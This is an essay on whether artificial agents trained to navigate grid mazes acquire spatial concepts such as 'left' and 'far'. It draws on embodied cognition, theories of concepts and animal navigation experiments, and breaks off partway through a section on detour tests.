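# Whether artificial agents acquire spatial concepts by interacting with an environment

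## What is being asked about agents and space?

A spatial concept is a concept of a place, a direction, a distance, or a relation such as "left of" or "between". Philosophers have argued for centuries about how far thought depends on the senses and the body, and the argument now extends to machines. Some researchers who train artificial agents to navigate simulated worlds hold that an agent comes to understand direction, distance and place by repeatedly acting and perceiving, and doesn't just link what it sees to what it does. The claim draws on embodied cognition, the family of views according to which having and using a body shapes thought or is part of it.

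Jin and Jia (2025), in *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, describe roughly the following kind of agent. It moves one square at a time through a ten-by-ten grid with some squares blocked. It sees only the squares around it and earns a reward for reaching a goal that it usually cannot see. After it has practised in thousands of mazes, its trainers put it in a new one. It wanders until it reaches the goal, then takes much shorter routes on later attempts from the same start.

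An agent that finds good routes may understand "left" and "far", or it may have learned only what to do in each of a very long list of cases, such as turning right when there is a wall ahead and a gap on the right. Such a list is a stimulus-response mapping, a learned rule that links present input to action without using a model of the environment that produces the input. As Jin and Jia themselves point out, either could produce good routes, so the dispute is about what goes on inside the agent and how that developed.

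### Inside a navigating agent

The part of the agent that learns is a neural network, a large set of simple units joined by connections of different strengths. Each unit holds a number that depends on the numbers of the units feeding into it, weighted by the strength of each connection. The agent's view of the maze sets the numbers at one end, and the numbers at the other end determine its move. Training gradually changes the connection strengths. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition* notes, a network of this sort computes without any obvious symbols or explicit rules, so nobody can simply look inside it for an entry labelled "left".

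Reinforcement learning trains a network to take actions that earn more reward. A reward usually counts for less the later it comes. If each step of delay multiplies its value by 0.9, a reward ten steps away is worth about 0.35 of its full value, and one twenty steps away about 0.12, so the training favours short routes. This discounting matters for the question of spatial concepts because an agent that estimates these values computes a number that shrinks as the goal gets further away, whether or not it has any idea of distance.

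A network that responds only to its current view has a problem in most mazes, because different places look the same. *Composing egocentric and allocentric maps for flexible navigation* (Shani and Dayan, 2026) uses grid worlds where this happens all the time, because opaque barriers hide much of the scene. If two corridors look identical but one requires a left turn and the other a right, no rule from view to action can get both right. A recurrent network gets around this with a memory called its hidden state, a set of numbers it carries from one step to the next. The hidden state at step *t* depends on the previous hidden state and the new input *x*ₜ: *h*ₜ = *f*(*h*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ). It could hold a map of the maze, or something much simpler, such as a record of the last few turns, which would tell the two corridors apart without representing where either one is.

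The maze is also a program. It takes the agent's move and computes what the agent sees next, and the agent uses what it sees to choose its next move. This loop between action and perception is called perception-action coupling, and it is what "interaction" means in this debate. It does not require a physical body. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, define an agent by such a loop and define embodiment as spatial presence in the physical world. By that definition the maze agent is not embodied, yet Jin and Jia describe what it learns as an embodied world model. The two papers use "embodied" in different senses and have only the loop in common.

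### Egocentric and allocentric location

An agent can locate a wall egocentrically, relative to its own body, or allocentrically, relative to the surroundings regardless of its own position. Suppose the agent is facing north at column 4, row 7 of a grid whose row numbers increase towards the north, and there is a wall at column 4, row 9. The wall's egocentric location is two squares ahead. When the agent turns to face east, the egocentric location changes to two squares to the left, but the allocentric location is still column 4, row 9.

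Actions, too, can be egocentric or allocentric. Shani and Dayan give their agent egocentric moves such as "go-forward" and "turn-90°-clockwise", as well as the allocentric moves North, East, South and West. Translating between the two sets requires knowing the agent's heading. For an agent facing east, "North" means turning 90° anticlockwise and then stepping forward.

In everyday use, "left" is egocentric, while "far" can be egocentric or allocentric, since a thing may be far from me or far from the door. An agent might therefore use "left" correctly without having an allocentric map, or have such a map and still misuse the word. According to *Distinct Neural Dynamics of Spatial Transformations* (2026), allocentric coding supports a stable layout of the surroundings, while egocentric coding supports the continuous updating that a moving body requires.

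Shani and Dayan argue against treating allocentric codes as real spatial knowledge and egocentric codes as habit, which they report neuroscientific models have mostly done. Their agent predicts which egocentric views will follow from each move, adds the resulting values to those from its allocentric predictions, and adapts quickly when the maze changes. The boundary between the two kinds of code is not neat in animals either. *Thinking of Oneself as Someone* (2026) describes a well-known model of rodent navigation in which one component encodes an object's distance from the animal but gives the object's bearing in allocentric terms. So an agent that uses an egocentric code may have learned more than stimulus-response associations, and an allocentric code is not enough to show that an agent has a concept.

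### Representation, concept, interaction

People who argue about the maze agent tend to treat three questions as one. The first is whether the agent represents space, meaning that something inside it stands for where things are and guides what it does. The second is whether that representation is a concept, a mental representation or ability that a thinker can use in many different thoughts, though what else a concept requires is disputed. The third is whether the agent had to interact with a world to get it. Existing systems show that the answer to one of these questions can be yes while the answer to another is no.

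An agent can interact with its environment without much internal representation. The roboticist Rodney Brooks built a robot, Allen, whose sensors connected directly to three competing mechanisms. One stopped and turned the robot when something stood in its path, one sent it off on a random heading, and one steered it towards a target. Brooks held that such a robot needs no internal model because it can use the world itself as the model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records a doubt about this. Allen's mechanisms pass each other signals that look much like "go ahead" and "stop", and whether these count as representations depends on one's theory of representation. That seems right, but a "stop" signal is much simpler than a map. The same entry gives an example from the philosopher Mohan Matthen that would require a map. A creature knows the way from A to B and from A to C, and works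 out from this how to get from B to C. Allen's three mechanisms offer no obvious way to do that.

A representation of space, in turn, need not be a concept. At every step, Shani and Dayan give their agent its exact column and row on a grid of twenty squares by twenty. They also build in the converter between compass directions and turns, and they start the agent off with predictions about which squares tend to follow which. It therefore has an allocentric representation of its position before it has learned anything in the maze. The agent uses the coordinates only in a sum that scores the four available moves. It cannot use them to judge that one barrier lies between two others, or that two routes are equally long. Shani and Dayan make no claim about concepts, and their agent does not have one on any account that requires a concept to be usable in many different thoughts. Finding coordinates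 inside this agent would also not show that it had learned them, because its builders put them there.

Finally, a system can represent spatial relations without having moved. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, cites work by the computational linguist Ellie Pavlick and colleagues on language models, networks that learn from text. Models trained on text about spatial directions arranged those directions internally in nearly the same structure as models also trained on images. One can reply that the text-trained models depend on the spatial experience of the people who wrote the text, but even then the learner itself did not have to act. Whether the model's arrangement of directions amounts to a concept is again a separate question, and Chalmers does not say that it does.

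### Cause or constituent

The claim that an agent had to act to acquire a spatial concept can be causal or constitutive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the difference with a scone. Baking powder and a hot oven both make a scone rise, but only the baking powder is part of the scone. On the causal reading, interaction is like the oven. An agent must move about to acquire the concept "left", but it would keep the concept even if it never moved again. On the constitutive reading, the capacity for interaction is like the baking powder, so having the concept "left" partly consists in being able to turn left, reach left, and anticipate how the view will shift. The two claims are easy to confuse, and standard definitions do not always separate them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied cognition* (2011) uses "embodied" for both, applying it to cognition in which the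 body plays a "causal or physically constitutive role".

Trainers could disconnect a trained maze agent from its controls and keep feeding it views of the maze. If interaction was only a cause, the agent would keep any spatial concept it had acquired. But if the ability to interact is part of the concept, the same pattern of numbers may remain in the agent and would no longer amount to the concept. Recording the agent's internal activity could not settle which description is correct, because the activity might be identical in both cases.

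In psychology, this dispute concerns vision. The philosopher Alva Noë holds that perceivers grasp spatial content only through their sensorimotor skills. He cites a study of people who wear lenses that swap left and right. They reach the wrong way at first, then correctly after practice, and Noë concludes that their visual experience has changed along with their skills. Prinz (2006), in *Putting the Brakes on Enactive Perception*, thinks it more likely that things still look reversed while the reaching adapts, much as people learn to comb their hair in a mirror without the reflection ever seeming to move. He adds that a change in vision would not establish Noë's view anyway, because watching a speaker's lips can change which sound one hears, and nobody concludes from this that hearing partly consists of seeing. The second reply is stronger, since the first depends on what lens-wearers experience,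 and Prinz admits that their reports are unclear on this. Both men are discussing perception, though, and a view about what it takes to see something on the left does not automatically apply to what it takes to think about it.

The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson gave the best-known causal account of concepts. They trace the concept "up" to living in an upright body, because nearly every movement we make changes, maintains or takes account of our up-down orientation. They suggest that a spherical creature would lack some human concepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this speculative, because there are no such creatures to test. Artificial agents are probably the nearest substitute, which is one reason experiments on them interest people who don't study navigation.

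### Sufficient and necessary

Jin and Jia conclude that sustained sensorimotor interaction is "sufficient" for a world model to emerge. A condition is sufficient if the result always follows when it holds, and necessary if the result never occurs without it. One agent that acts and develops a representation of space is at most evidence that interaction is sufficient in combination with the rest of the set-up, including the type of network, the reward and the supply of practice mazes. It is not evidence that acting was necessary, because the same network might have learned as much from a recording of another agent's travels. Evidence for necessity has to come from learners that fail because they do not act, and a single learner that succeeds without acting would refute the claim that acting is necessary.

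The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition* reports that traditional embodied theories all treat embodiment as necessary for cognition. Ma and Narayanan accept that embodiment is sufficient for intelligence but deny that it is necessary. They argue that intelligence requires grounding, which connects an internal representation to the things in the world that it is about, and they think an agent that acts only on digital data can have it. They still regard interaction as essential for understanding cause and effect, and drop only the requirement of a physical body. They also allow that physical intuition may require embodiment, but answer that intelligence can do without it. This leaves open whether an agent needs a body to acquire spatial concepts such as "left" and "far".

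Noë ties spatial content to bodily skill, and Lakoff and Johnson derive basic spatial concepts from bodily experience. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) sets out a constraint according to which sensorimotor coupling is part of what intelligence is, but rates it as more contested than the need for grounding or causal reasoning. By contrast, Prinz rejects the constitutive link between action and perception, and Chalmers denies that thought in general requires senses or a capacity for bodily action.

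Whether an agent has spatial concepts is a separate question from whether it is conscious. An agent could conceivably use "left" in many thoughts without being conscious, and Ma and Narayanan class consciousness as a feature of human intelligence that intelligence in general does not require. The two questions may not be entirely separate for space, however. Chalmers is inclined to think that one element of the human concept of space is anchored in perceptual experience, and a thinker without such experience would have only a structural or mathematical conception.

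## What does it take to have a spatial concept?

Suppose a researcher finds a unit in a maze agent's network that is active whenever, and only when, the goal is to the agent's left. This holds even in mazes the agent has never visited and when walls hide the goal. Nearly everyone would agree that the unit carries information about where the goal is, but philosophers disagree about what else must be true for the agent to have the concept "left".

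Theories of concepts disagree partly because they answer different questions. Khalidi (2023), in *Concepts*, separates what makes something the concept of an apple and not of an orange from what it is for a thinker to have a concept. A theory might explain what the left unit stands for and leave open whether the agent has a concept of it. Khalidi also contrasts minimalist theories, which require an ability to tell things apart plus some ability to combine representations, with intellectualist theories, which require language and higher cognitive abilities. An intellectualist can deny that a maze agent has concepts because it doesn't talk, while a minimalist has to check whether it can tell things apart and combine representations.

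### Reliable discrimination

The least demanding view is that an agent has the concept "left" if it responds one way to things on its left and another way to everything else. Experimenters like this criterion because they can test it. People who study animals often use "concept" in roughly this sense when they ask whether an animal's responses extend to new members of a category. The left unit is enough for the agent to meet this criterion.

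If sorting things into kinds were enough for having a concept, a great many things would have one. The philosopher Robert Brandom points out that iron rusts in wet surroundings and not in dry ones, so a lump of iron sorts its environments into two kinds. Excluding things that don't think would not solve the problem, because it also arises in people. English speakers hear a sharp difference between the sounds "r" and "l" and rely on it in every conversation, but hearing the difference does not require a representation of "r" that they could use in deliberate thought.

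Having a spatial concept seems to require that the thinker can use the representation for something beyond discrimination. A defender could ask for more impressive discrimination, such as success in unfamiliar mazes, which would exclude an agent that had memorised its training mazes. But this would not exclude the speech sounds, since listeners recognise an "r" in voices they have never heard before.

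### The generality constraint

Gareth Evans, in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), held that thoughts have parts that a thinker can recombine. His generality constraint requires that anyone who can think "*a* is *F*" can also think "*a* is *G*" if they have a concept of *G*, and "*b* is *F*" if they can think about *b*. An agent that can think that the goal is to the left and that a wall is ahead must therefore be able to think that the goal is ahead and that a wall is to the left.

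Evans had earlier used a miniature language to show what difference such parts make. It has ten names and ten predicates, which yield a hundred sentences. One speaker learns the meaning of each sentence separately, while another learns the twenty words and works out the sentences from them. Both understand the same hundred sentences. But if they each learn an eleventh name from a single new sentence, the second speaker can understand nine more sentences that contain it, while the first understands only the one they learned. If the second speaker forgets a predicate, they lose all the sentences that contain it at once.

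The left unit resembles one of the first speaker's sentences. Its activity corresponds to "the goal is to the left" as a whole, with no separate part for "left". Training might have independently shaped other units for "a wall is to the left" and "the goal is ahead". To meet Evans's requirement, the network would need a component for "left" that it uses for the goal, walls and anything else it can represent. This component could be a pattern spread over many units.

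Grush (2018), in *Understanding Evans*, explains why Evans expected thinkers to have this ability. Evans thought that to understand a predicate, one must know what sort of thing it applies to and what makes one such thing different from another. Grush imagines a pupil who has misunderstood the mathematics teacher and believes that numbers are written numerals, which differ in shape. The pupil cannot understand "is prime". Once the pupil learns that numbers differ by their position in a series, they can understand the thought that any given number is prime, even when it is false. On Evans's view, physical objects differ by where they are, so a thinker who understands what it is for an object at some location to be *F* can entertain that thought about any object. Grush adds that a person who applies "has mass" only to visible things has not understood it, even if a demonstration with a heavy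 weight went well. By the same reasoning, an agent that could apply "left" only to its goal would not understand "left".

The usual objection is that the constraint is too strict. Evans required only combinations that make sense, such as a predicate of numbers applied to a number, but human thinkers may not manage even all of these. Cussins, in *Subjectivity, Objectivity and Frames of Reference in Evans's Theory of Thought*, raises the possibility that the constraint describes an ideal that human concepts only approach.

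Camp (2009), in *Putting Thoughts to Work*, sets a weaker requirement: a thinker must be able to entertain many, but not necessarily all, of the thoughts that recombination would produce. This makes having a concept partly a matter of degree, which seems reasonable. It also makes the criterion easy to meet by accident in a simple world. Suppose a maze contains only goals, walls and openings, and the agent distinguishes four directions. A network could easily learn a separate response to each of the twelve combinations. Success with all twelve would therefore be little evidence of a concept unless the agent handled some of them without separate training.

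### Thinking about what is not there

Camp also thinks recombination is not enough, and adds stimulus-independence, the ability to use a representation when nothing in the present surroundings triggers it. A parking sensor lacks this ability because it can pair any distance with any bearing, but only when something is behind the car. Shea (2022), in *Concepts as plug & play devices*, gives similar weight to stimulus-independence, and observes that most research on concepts has neglected it because experiments usually have people respond to a stimulus. People do much of their thinking about what to do when they have no stimulus to respond to.

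The left unit meets this condition only in part. It stays active when walls hide the goal, so it does not depend on the current view alone. A recurrent network could achieve this by carrying information about the goal forward in its hidden state. But the unit is active only when the goal is on the left. The agent would be using "left" independently of the stimulus if it stood at a junction with the goal on its right and worked out that the goal would be on its left when it came back along another corridor.

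Quilty-Dunn denies that stimulus-independence is a condition on concepts. He defends a view he associates with the philosopher Jerry Fodor, that concepts are representations of a certain sort and that having them does not in principle require any particular mental ability. He also argues from experiments on perception that our representations of the objects we see already have a conceptual structure, and that this structure develops before creatures can use it in inference. If he is right, an infant could have a concept that it can apply only to what is in front of it.

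Camp can answer that the ability to think about absent situations makes conceptual thought flexible, so a notion of "concept" that leaves it out explains less. I find this persuasive for navigating agents because the dispute is over whether they do more than react. It doesn't refute Quilty-Dunn, who is concerned with the kind of representation involved, not its usefulness.

### Places that stay where they are

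Evans also thought that a thinker must be able to conceive of a place as existing whether or not anyone perceives it. *Objectivity Without Space* distinguishes two senses of "objective". One applies to things that exist independently of any mind, and the other applies to beliefs, theories and other things that are about something. The squares of a maze can exist independently of the agent however crude the agent is, but Evans's requirement concerns how the agent represents them.

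Grush explains that Evans requires a thinker to be able to coordinate egocentric space with objective, or allocentric, space. When an agent turns from north to south, a goal on its left is then on its right, though the goal stays in the same column and row. The left unit switches off during the turn, as it would if someone had moved the goal. To represent the goal as not having moved, the agent needs something that links the two views to one place.

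Evans proposed that a cognitive map could supply this. In the passages that Cussins quotes, a map represents the spatial relations of several things at once, so a thinker can still identify a place after a few of those things have moved. Evans adds that to have an objective model of the world, a thinker must grasp that they are somewhere in it. Coordinates that an agent could not connect with what it sees would fail this test. Shani and Dayan's agent has coordinates and a built-in converter, so it comes closer, but it still cannot use them in many different thoughts.

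Campbell (1994) argues in *Objects and Objectivity* that an agent needs less of this just to keep track of a place than many philosophers have supposed. An animal can keep track of its nest by continually updating the nest's distance and direction as it moves, without having to think about objects or even about itself. Campbell is replying to a common argument that places are so alike that one can tell them apart only by the physical objects in them.

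He also describes a model of how rats find a platform hidden under cloudy water. While on the platform, the rat records its distance from each landmark around the pool. On a later swim, it compares those distances with its current ones. If a landmark is three metres away but was two metres from the platform, the rat swims towards it; if the landmark is closer than it was from the platform, the rat swims away from it. The rat's course is the sum of these pulls towards and away from the landmarks. Stable pools of light would work as well as solid landmarks. The model doesn't require any record of how the landmarks are related to one another, so the rat could reach an unseen place from any starting point without having a cognitive map in Evans's sense.

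Campbell distinguishes this practical grasp of space from a detached one. For an animal with a practical grasp, spatial relations matter only through their effects on what it perceives and does. A thinker with a detached grasp understands how objects in general move and interact, and regards itself as one of them. The left unit only helps to steer the agent, so its role is practical.

Brewer (1994), in *Thoughts about Objects, Places and Times*, suspects that the difference lies in how a thinker uses a representation, not in the representation itself. He uses the same mental layout of Oxford to find his way home and to consider which of several people would arrive somewhere first. He suggests that someone with brain damage might reason well about a map but get lost in the street, while another creature might do the reverse. This is a good reason not to infer a primitive representation from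 purely practical behaviour. But if a concept is an ability, a difference in how thinkers use a representation can still be a difference in their concepts.

An account of objectivity can also go too far in excluding the thinker's own point of view. Cussins argues that a thinker with a complete map and no egocentric point of view could not distinguish an actual world from a fictional one. For him, objectivity lies in being able to coordinate several ways of finding the same thing. A person looking for a house may have its street number, a map, a friend's directions and a memory of its appearance, and can use each to correct the others. On this account, the agent would still need its left unit after acquiring a map.

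Evans also does not require a thinker always to know where a thing is. Campbell later objected that a person who sees a tomato in a mirror, without realizing it is a mirror, can think "that tomato" while being wrong about where it is. Grush replies that Evans requires only the ability to find the thing, as when someone homes in on a beetle gnawing inside a beam. An agent that misjudges the goal's position could therefore still be thinking about the goal, provided its skills would lead it there.

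### Having the right content

Fodor, Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan start by asking what makes a representation about one thing rather than another. Fodor and Dretske appeal to a privileged informational connection between the representation and the thing. Millikan appeals to history, and holds that a representation is about *X* if natural selection or learning preserved a pattern of behaviour because it worked in dealing with *X*. Training could provide such a history. If the left unit makes certain moves more likely, and those moves earned reward because the goal was on the left, training preserved the unit's connections for that reason. The unit could then represent the goal's direction without recombining with other representations.

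The unit may not represent "left", though. In open mazes, turning left is usually a good idea when the goal is on the left, so the unit might instead represent the value of a left turn. These differ when a wall forces the agent to go right first, because the goal is on the left but turning left is not useful. If a decoy on the left also activates the unit, we would want to say that the unit misrepresents the decoy, rather than that it represents "goal or decoy". Fodor's solution is that decoys activate the unit only because goals do, whereas goals would activate it even if decoys did not. A further problem is whether such a unit can represent real directions when its maze is only a simulation.

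*Atomism, pluralism, and conceptual content* raises the worry that, if a theory of this kind does fix the content, a thinker could have the concept of a watch and yet reason with it in an "almost arbitrarily bizarre" way. Likewise, an agent might have the concept "left" and see no conflict in a thing being both wholly to its left and wholly to its right.

Fodor can reply that a confused thinker still has thoughts about the thing in question. People who believe that arthritis occurs in muscles are wrong about arthritis, so they must be thinking about it. This reply works better for arthritis than for "left" or "between". The same paper notes that even philosophers who favour this approach tend to explain logical concepts by their role in inference, and spatial relations seem somewhat similar. For example, if one square is between two others, it is between them in whichever order we name them.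 If someone rejected that, we would wonder whether they meant "between" at all.

### Giving reasons

Inferentialists hold that such connections are the basis of content. Wilfrid Sellars argued that reliably saying "green" in front of green things is not enough to report that they are green, because a report has a place in the practice of giving and asking for reasons. Brandom, who developed this view, compares a parrot that squawks "red" at red things to a thermostat. A person may say "red" in the same circumstances as the parrot, but also knows what follows from the claim and what would count against it.

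The left unit is far from enough for the concept of left. Connecting it to a loudspeaker that announced "left" would only make the agent like Brandom's parrot. To have the concept, the agent would have to grasp, for instance, that a thing on its left will be on its right after it turns around. On Brandom's full view, it would also have to be able to defend the claim that something is on its left and to withdraw that claim when challenged.

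This seems to imply that no creature without language has concepts. Michael Dummett accepted that consequence, and held that no task could show that such an animal has them. Nelson (2020), in *What Frege asked Alex the parrot*, objects to Brandom's comparison with rusting by appealing to Alex, an African grey parrot trained by the psychologist Irene Pepperberg. In one experiment, Alex learned the names of the numerals 7 and 8 and that they come after 6. He then applied the names correctly to groups of seven and eight objects. Nobody had taught him to do so, and he seems to have worked this out himself.

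An inferentialist could concede that Alex makes inferences and still insist that he does not give reasons. But this separates two requirements that Brandom treats as one, and a navigating agent might meet only the weaker one, making inferences. Matthen's creature would meet it by working out the way from B to C from its routes out of A. If B is three squares east of A, and C is one square east and four north of A, then C is two squares west and four north of B. An agent that does this subtraction draws a conclusion about space, even though it could not defend that conclusion to anyone.

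### Concepts without language

In *Animal minds and the possession of concepts*, Newen and Bartels (2007) propose criteria for having a concept that an animal could meet without speaking. Roughly, the animal must recognise a property reliably, and its classification must not depend on a single triggering stimulus. It must also distinguish the property from the object that has it, so that it can recognise several properties in one object and the same property in several objects. Finally, the property must belong to a small network of related properties, such as red, green and blue under colour. Alex the parrot is a good candidate because he could look at one object and answer a question about either its colour or its shape.

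For "left", this would mean that the agent can represent the same goal as sometimes on its left and sometimes on its right, can also represent walls as on its left, and treats "left" as one of several alternative directions. The left unit alone does not separate the direction from the goal. Adding three similar units for the other directions, wired so that only one can be active at a time, would easily produce a set of alternatives but still not separate direction from goal. The criteria therefore have to work together.

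Newen and Tobias Starzak later proposed criteria for animal belief. The first, according to Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *What it means when animals have beliefs* (2020), is the flexible use of information about the world. A left unit that could only make a left turn more likely would not allow such flexibility. An agent would use the same unit more flexibly if it used it both to approach a goal when it wanted the reward and to avoid the goal once it had become harmful.

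### Linking thought to a map

On Nicholas Shea's account, cognitive maps and concepts do different jobs. In *Concepts at the Interface* (2024), he describes concepts as elements of deliberate thought that a thinker can freely recombine, and that also give access to information in special-purpose systems, including the brain's cognitive map and the systems that handle perception, movement and emotion.

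Fisher's *Distinctively Human* illustrates the two roles with lavender. From the premise that lavender is a purple plant, a person can infer that some plants are purple. The person can also use the concept to imagine how lavender would look beside the front door, and decide to plant it there without first turning the image into a list of premises. Similarly, a thinker could use a concept of "left" both in general reasoning and to consult a map or imagine a turn. Shea argues that this combination makes human thought powerful. Special-purpose systems contain detailed knowledge but rely on limiting assumptions, which reasoning can go beyond.

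The left unit would be part of a special-purpose system for navigation. Even a perfect map would be only a resource for concepts until something outside the map could use it and combine the result with thoughts about other matters. This standard is demanding, and one may object that it turns a description of human minds into a requirement for every thinker. Fisher does treat access to special-purpose systems as a test of genuinely having a concept, and concludes that chatbots fail it.

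In his reply to Fisher in *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, Shea treats "concept" as a theoretical term that can be defined in several ways. A narrow definition might require only general-purpose combination. Young children, some computational systems and perhaps some animals would then have concepts, but this would not by itself give them the powers of human thought. Shea allows that human concepts may not recombine freely. If so, he would revise his theory but still call them concepts.

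Shea recommends saying which abilities we mean and what they explain. This is good advice for maze agents, because "it has the concept 'left'" can mean anything from steering reliably to defending a claim. The table shows what each account requires and how close the left unit would bring an agent to meeting those requirements.

| Account | What the agent must have or be able to do | What the left unit provides |
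|---|---|---|
| Reliable discrimination | Respond differently when something is on its left | Enough, at least for the goal |
| Evans's generality constraint | Combine "left" with everything else it can think about, wherever the combination makes sense | Not enough: "left" and "goal" are not separate |
| Camp's weaker version | Form many such combinations, including when nothing present triggers them | Not enough, though the unit does work when walls hide the goal |
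| Objectivity, following Evans | Relate what is on its left to a place that stays put when it turns | The egocentric half only |
| Detached grasp of space, following Campbell | Understand how objects in general move and interact, itself included | A practical aid to steering only |
| Informational and teleological theories | Have a representation with the right causal connections or history | Possibly enough, if its content is direction and not the value of a turn |
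| Inferentialism | Grasp what follows from "it is on the left" and, on Brandom's view, give reasons for it | Almost nothing |
| Newen and Bartels | Separate direction from object and treat "left" as one of several directions | Reliable recognition only |
| Shea's full account | Recombine "left" freely in thought and use it to consult a map or imagine a movement | Part of a special-purpose system |
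| Shea's narrow definition | Combine "left" with other representations for general purposes | Not enough |

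## What would tell a spatial concept from a set of learned responses?

Animal researchers have tried for eighty years to find out how little an animal could know about space and still find its way. Their explanations can be ranked by how much spatial knowledge they attribute to the navigator. A tester has to rule out the explanations that require less knowledge before good navigation can count as evidence of a concept.

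### From a rule to a map

The simplest learned response is a rule without memory, such as "approach the apple tree". *The Map's Design* (2025) describes a hypothetical squirrel that wanders at random until it sees or smells the tree. If the squirrel leaves by an unfamiliar route, nothing it has learned will bring it back. A navigator that has memorised a route does better because it has learned a series of places and what to do at each, but Warren (2019) points out in *Non Euclidean navigation* that it can only repeat paths it already knows.

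An agent keeps a running vector by path integration, adding up its own movements as it travels. If the movements are *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on, each with a length and a direction, the straight line back to the start is −(*d*₁ + *d*₂ + …). A graph records which places connect to which, as the London Underground map does, so an agent can join familiar stretches into a new route. A labelled graph adds rough lengths for the connections and rough angles at the junctions. A metric map gives every place a position in one coordinate system, so the distance and direction between any two places follow from their positions.

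Suppose an agent leaves home and walks 4 m north, 3 m east, and 4 m south. Someone then clears the ground so that the agent can walk in any direction. An agent that knows only the route retraces its steps and walks 11 m to get home. The north and south legs cancel, so home is 3 m west. An agent that has kept track of its distance and direction from home, or that has a map, walks straight there.

Suppose an agent has walked 4 m, 3 m and 4 m along three sides of a rectangle. Its trip home cannot show whether it has a map or only a vector to its starting point, because either would lead it there. A trip to the first corner might. Retracing the route to that corner takes 4 + 3 = 7 m. An agent with only the vector can go home and set out again, which also takes 3 + 4 = 7 m. An agent with a map can cut straight across, which takes √(3² + 4²) = 5 m.

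| What the agent has stored | Trip home | Trip to the first corner |
|---|---|---|
| Rule without memory | Reliable only if home is in view | Reliable only if the corner is in view |
| Memorised route | 11 m | 7 m |
| Running vector to the start | 3 m | 7 m, by way of home |
| Graph without lengths or angles | 11 m | 7 m |
| Labelled graph | About 3 m | About 5 m |
| Metric map | 3 m | 5 m |

The plain graph does no better than the route here because the walk never crossed itself, so there were no stretches to recombine. The labelled graph is harder for the tester to rule out, because an agent that has one can add up the remembered legs and turns between two places and get roughly the right direction without a coordinate system.

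An agent can also find the 5 m path by combining stored vectors. In *Vector-based navigation in desert ants* (2024), Voegeli, Sommer and colleagues trained ants to visit two feeders, 4.5 m and 5.7 m from the nest, along closed channels that hid everything except a strip of sky. They then removed the first feeder and opened a cross-channel there, which led towards the second feeder, 4.1 m away, in one direction and to nothing in the other. Of 60 ants, 40 were on the second feeder's side when they first turned back. Seventeen ants that knew only one feeder split almost evenly between the two sides. The ants had never walked between the feeders and had no landmarks, so they must have combined two remembered vectors. An agent that remembered the first corner as "4 m north of home", and knew that it now stood 3 m east of home, could find the 5 m path in the same way.

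Such an ant arguably has a map already. According to *The internal maps of insects*, vectors that share an origin and a compass are at least implicitly a geometric map. Voegeli and colleagues treat vectors and maps as rival hypotheses, but the disagreement is partly about what "map" means. Whether the agent has spatial concepts depends more on how many pairs of places it can relate, and for how many purposes, because the generality constraint requires recombination, with or without coordinates.

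### Eighty years of shortcuts

The psychologist Edward Tolman, who introduced the term "cognitive map", thought that taking a new shortcut would show that a rat had one. In 1946 he and his colleagues trained rats to reach food by a roundabout path. They then blocked the path and offered the rats 18 straight ones that fanned out. Of the 53 rats that chose, 19 took the path that led close to where the food had been.

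*Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (Duvelle and Grieves, 2026) collects 47 experiments of this kind from 13 published studies, including the original. Animals or people took the shortcut more often than chance in only 17 per cent of the experiments. In 32 per cent they preferred the paths next to the blocked one, and in 26 per cent they had no preference.

Tolman had placed a lamp behind the food, and Warren thinks the rats simply headed for the lamp. Duvelle and Grieves are less sure, because rats hardly ever followed the lamp when later experimenters moved it, although people in virtual versions of the maze did. They find no single explanation for why Tolman's result was so different, but they cannot rule out the lamp, because he never tested the rats with the lamp and the food in different places.

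Failure in the maze is hard to interpret too. A rat that meets 18 new paths may explore or become frightened, even if it knows where the food is. Wilson and Wilson (2018), in *Failure to demonstrate short-cutting in a replication and extension*, tested people in a virtual version of the maze and then asked them to point to the goal. According to Duvelle and Grieves, the group that used the shortcut most was no better at pointing than the others. Some people evidently knew where the goal was but still chose another path.

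Bennett (1996), in *Do Animals Have Cognitive Maps*, listed three simpler explanations for an animal's shortcut that an experiment must exclude. The animal may have travelled that way before, it may be using path integration, or it may recognise a familiar landmark from a new angle and walk towards it. Bennett found no study of any species, humans included, that had excluded all three, and recommended giving up the term "cognitive map". These checks are much easier with artificial agents, because their trainers can log every step, delete every landmark, and move an agent to another square without giving it any signal that it has moved.

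A similar argument about honeybees has lasted a long time, even though the experiments have improved. In 1986 James Gould reported that bees flew new shortcuts between two feeding sites. Other groups could not repeat this, or could do so only when the bees could see prominent landmarks near the other site. The neurobiologist Randolf Menzel and his colleagues later caught bees as they left a feeder, carried them elsewhere in a dark box, and tracked them by radar. *The Waggle Dance as an Intended Flight* reports that each bee first flew the course that would have taken it home from the feeder. It then searched for a while, and finally flew straight for several hundred metres, either to the hive or to the feeder and then the hive. The bee could not see the hive or the feeder from where it began that last flight.

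Menzel takes this as evidence of a map. Cruse and Wehner (2011), in *No Need for a Cognitive Map*, reproduced the same behaviour in a model that keeps separate memories without combining them into a map. Menzel's group then used anaesthesia to shift the bees' internal clocks, which bees need in order to use the sun as a compass. According to Scientific American, the bees set off in the wrong direction and then corrected themselves. Fred Dyer, who had earlier tested Gould's claim, agreed that this was good evidence against a type of vector addition tied to the sun, but still wasn't convinced that the bees had a map.

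Dhein (2023), in *The cognitive map debate in insects*, argues that the dispute over whether insects have cognitive maps persists because the competing groups have different aims and theoretical commitments. That is probably part of the reason. Another is that many different models do without a map, so when an experiment refutes one, someone can propose a slightly richer one. A maze agent's shortcut is therefore good evidence against the mapless models its trainers have specified and tested, but weak evidence that the agent has a map.

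### Other ways to change the journey

Detours are an obvious way to test whether someone has only memorised routes. In *From Cognitive Maps to Cognitive Graphs* (Chrastil and Warren, 2014), people explored a virtual hedge maze for ten minutes and then had to walk from one object to another, sometimes with the shortest route blocked. On 90 per cent of the trials where they succeeded despite a block, they took a route they had never walked before, so they had learned more than routes. They also knew something about length, because when two routes passed through the same number of junctions, they took the shorter one on 63 per cent of successful trials and the longer one on 22 per cent. Either a labelled graph or a map would explain all of these results.

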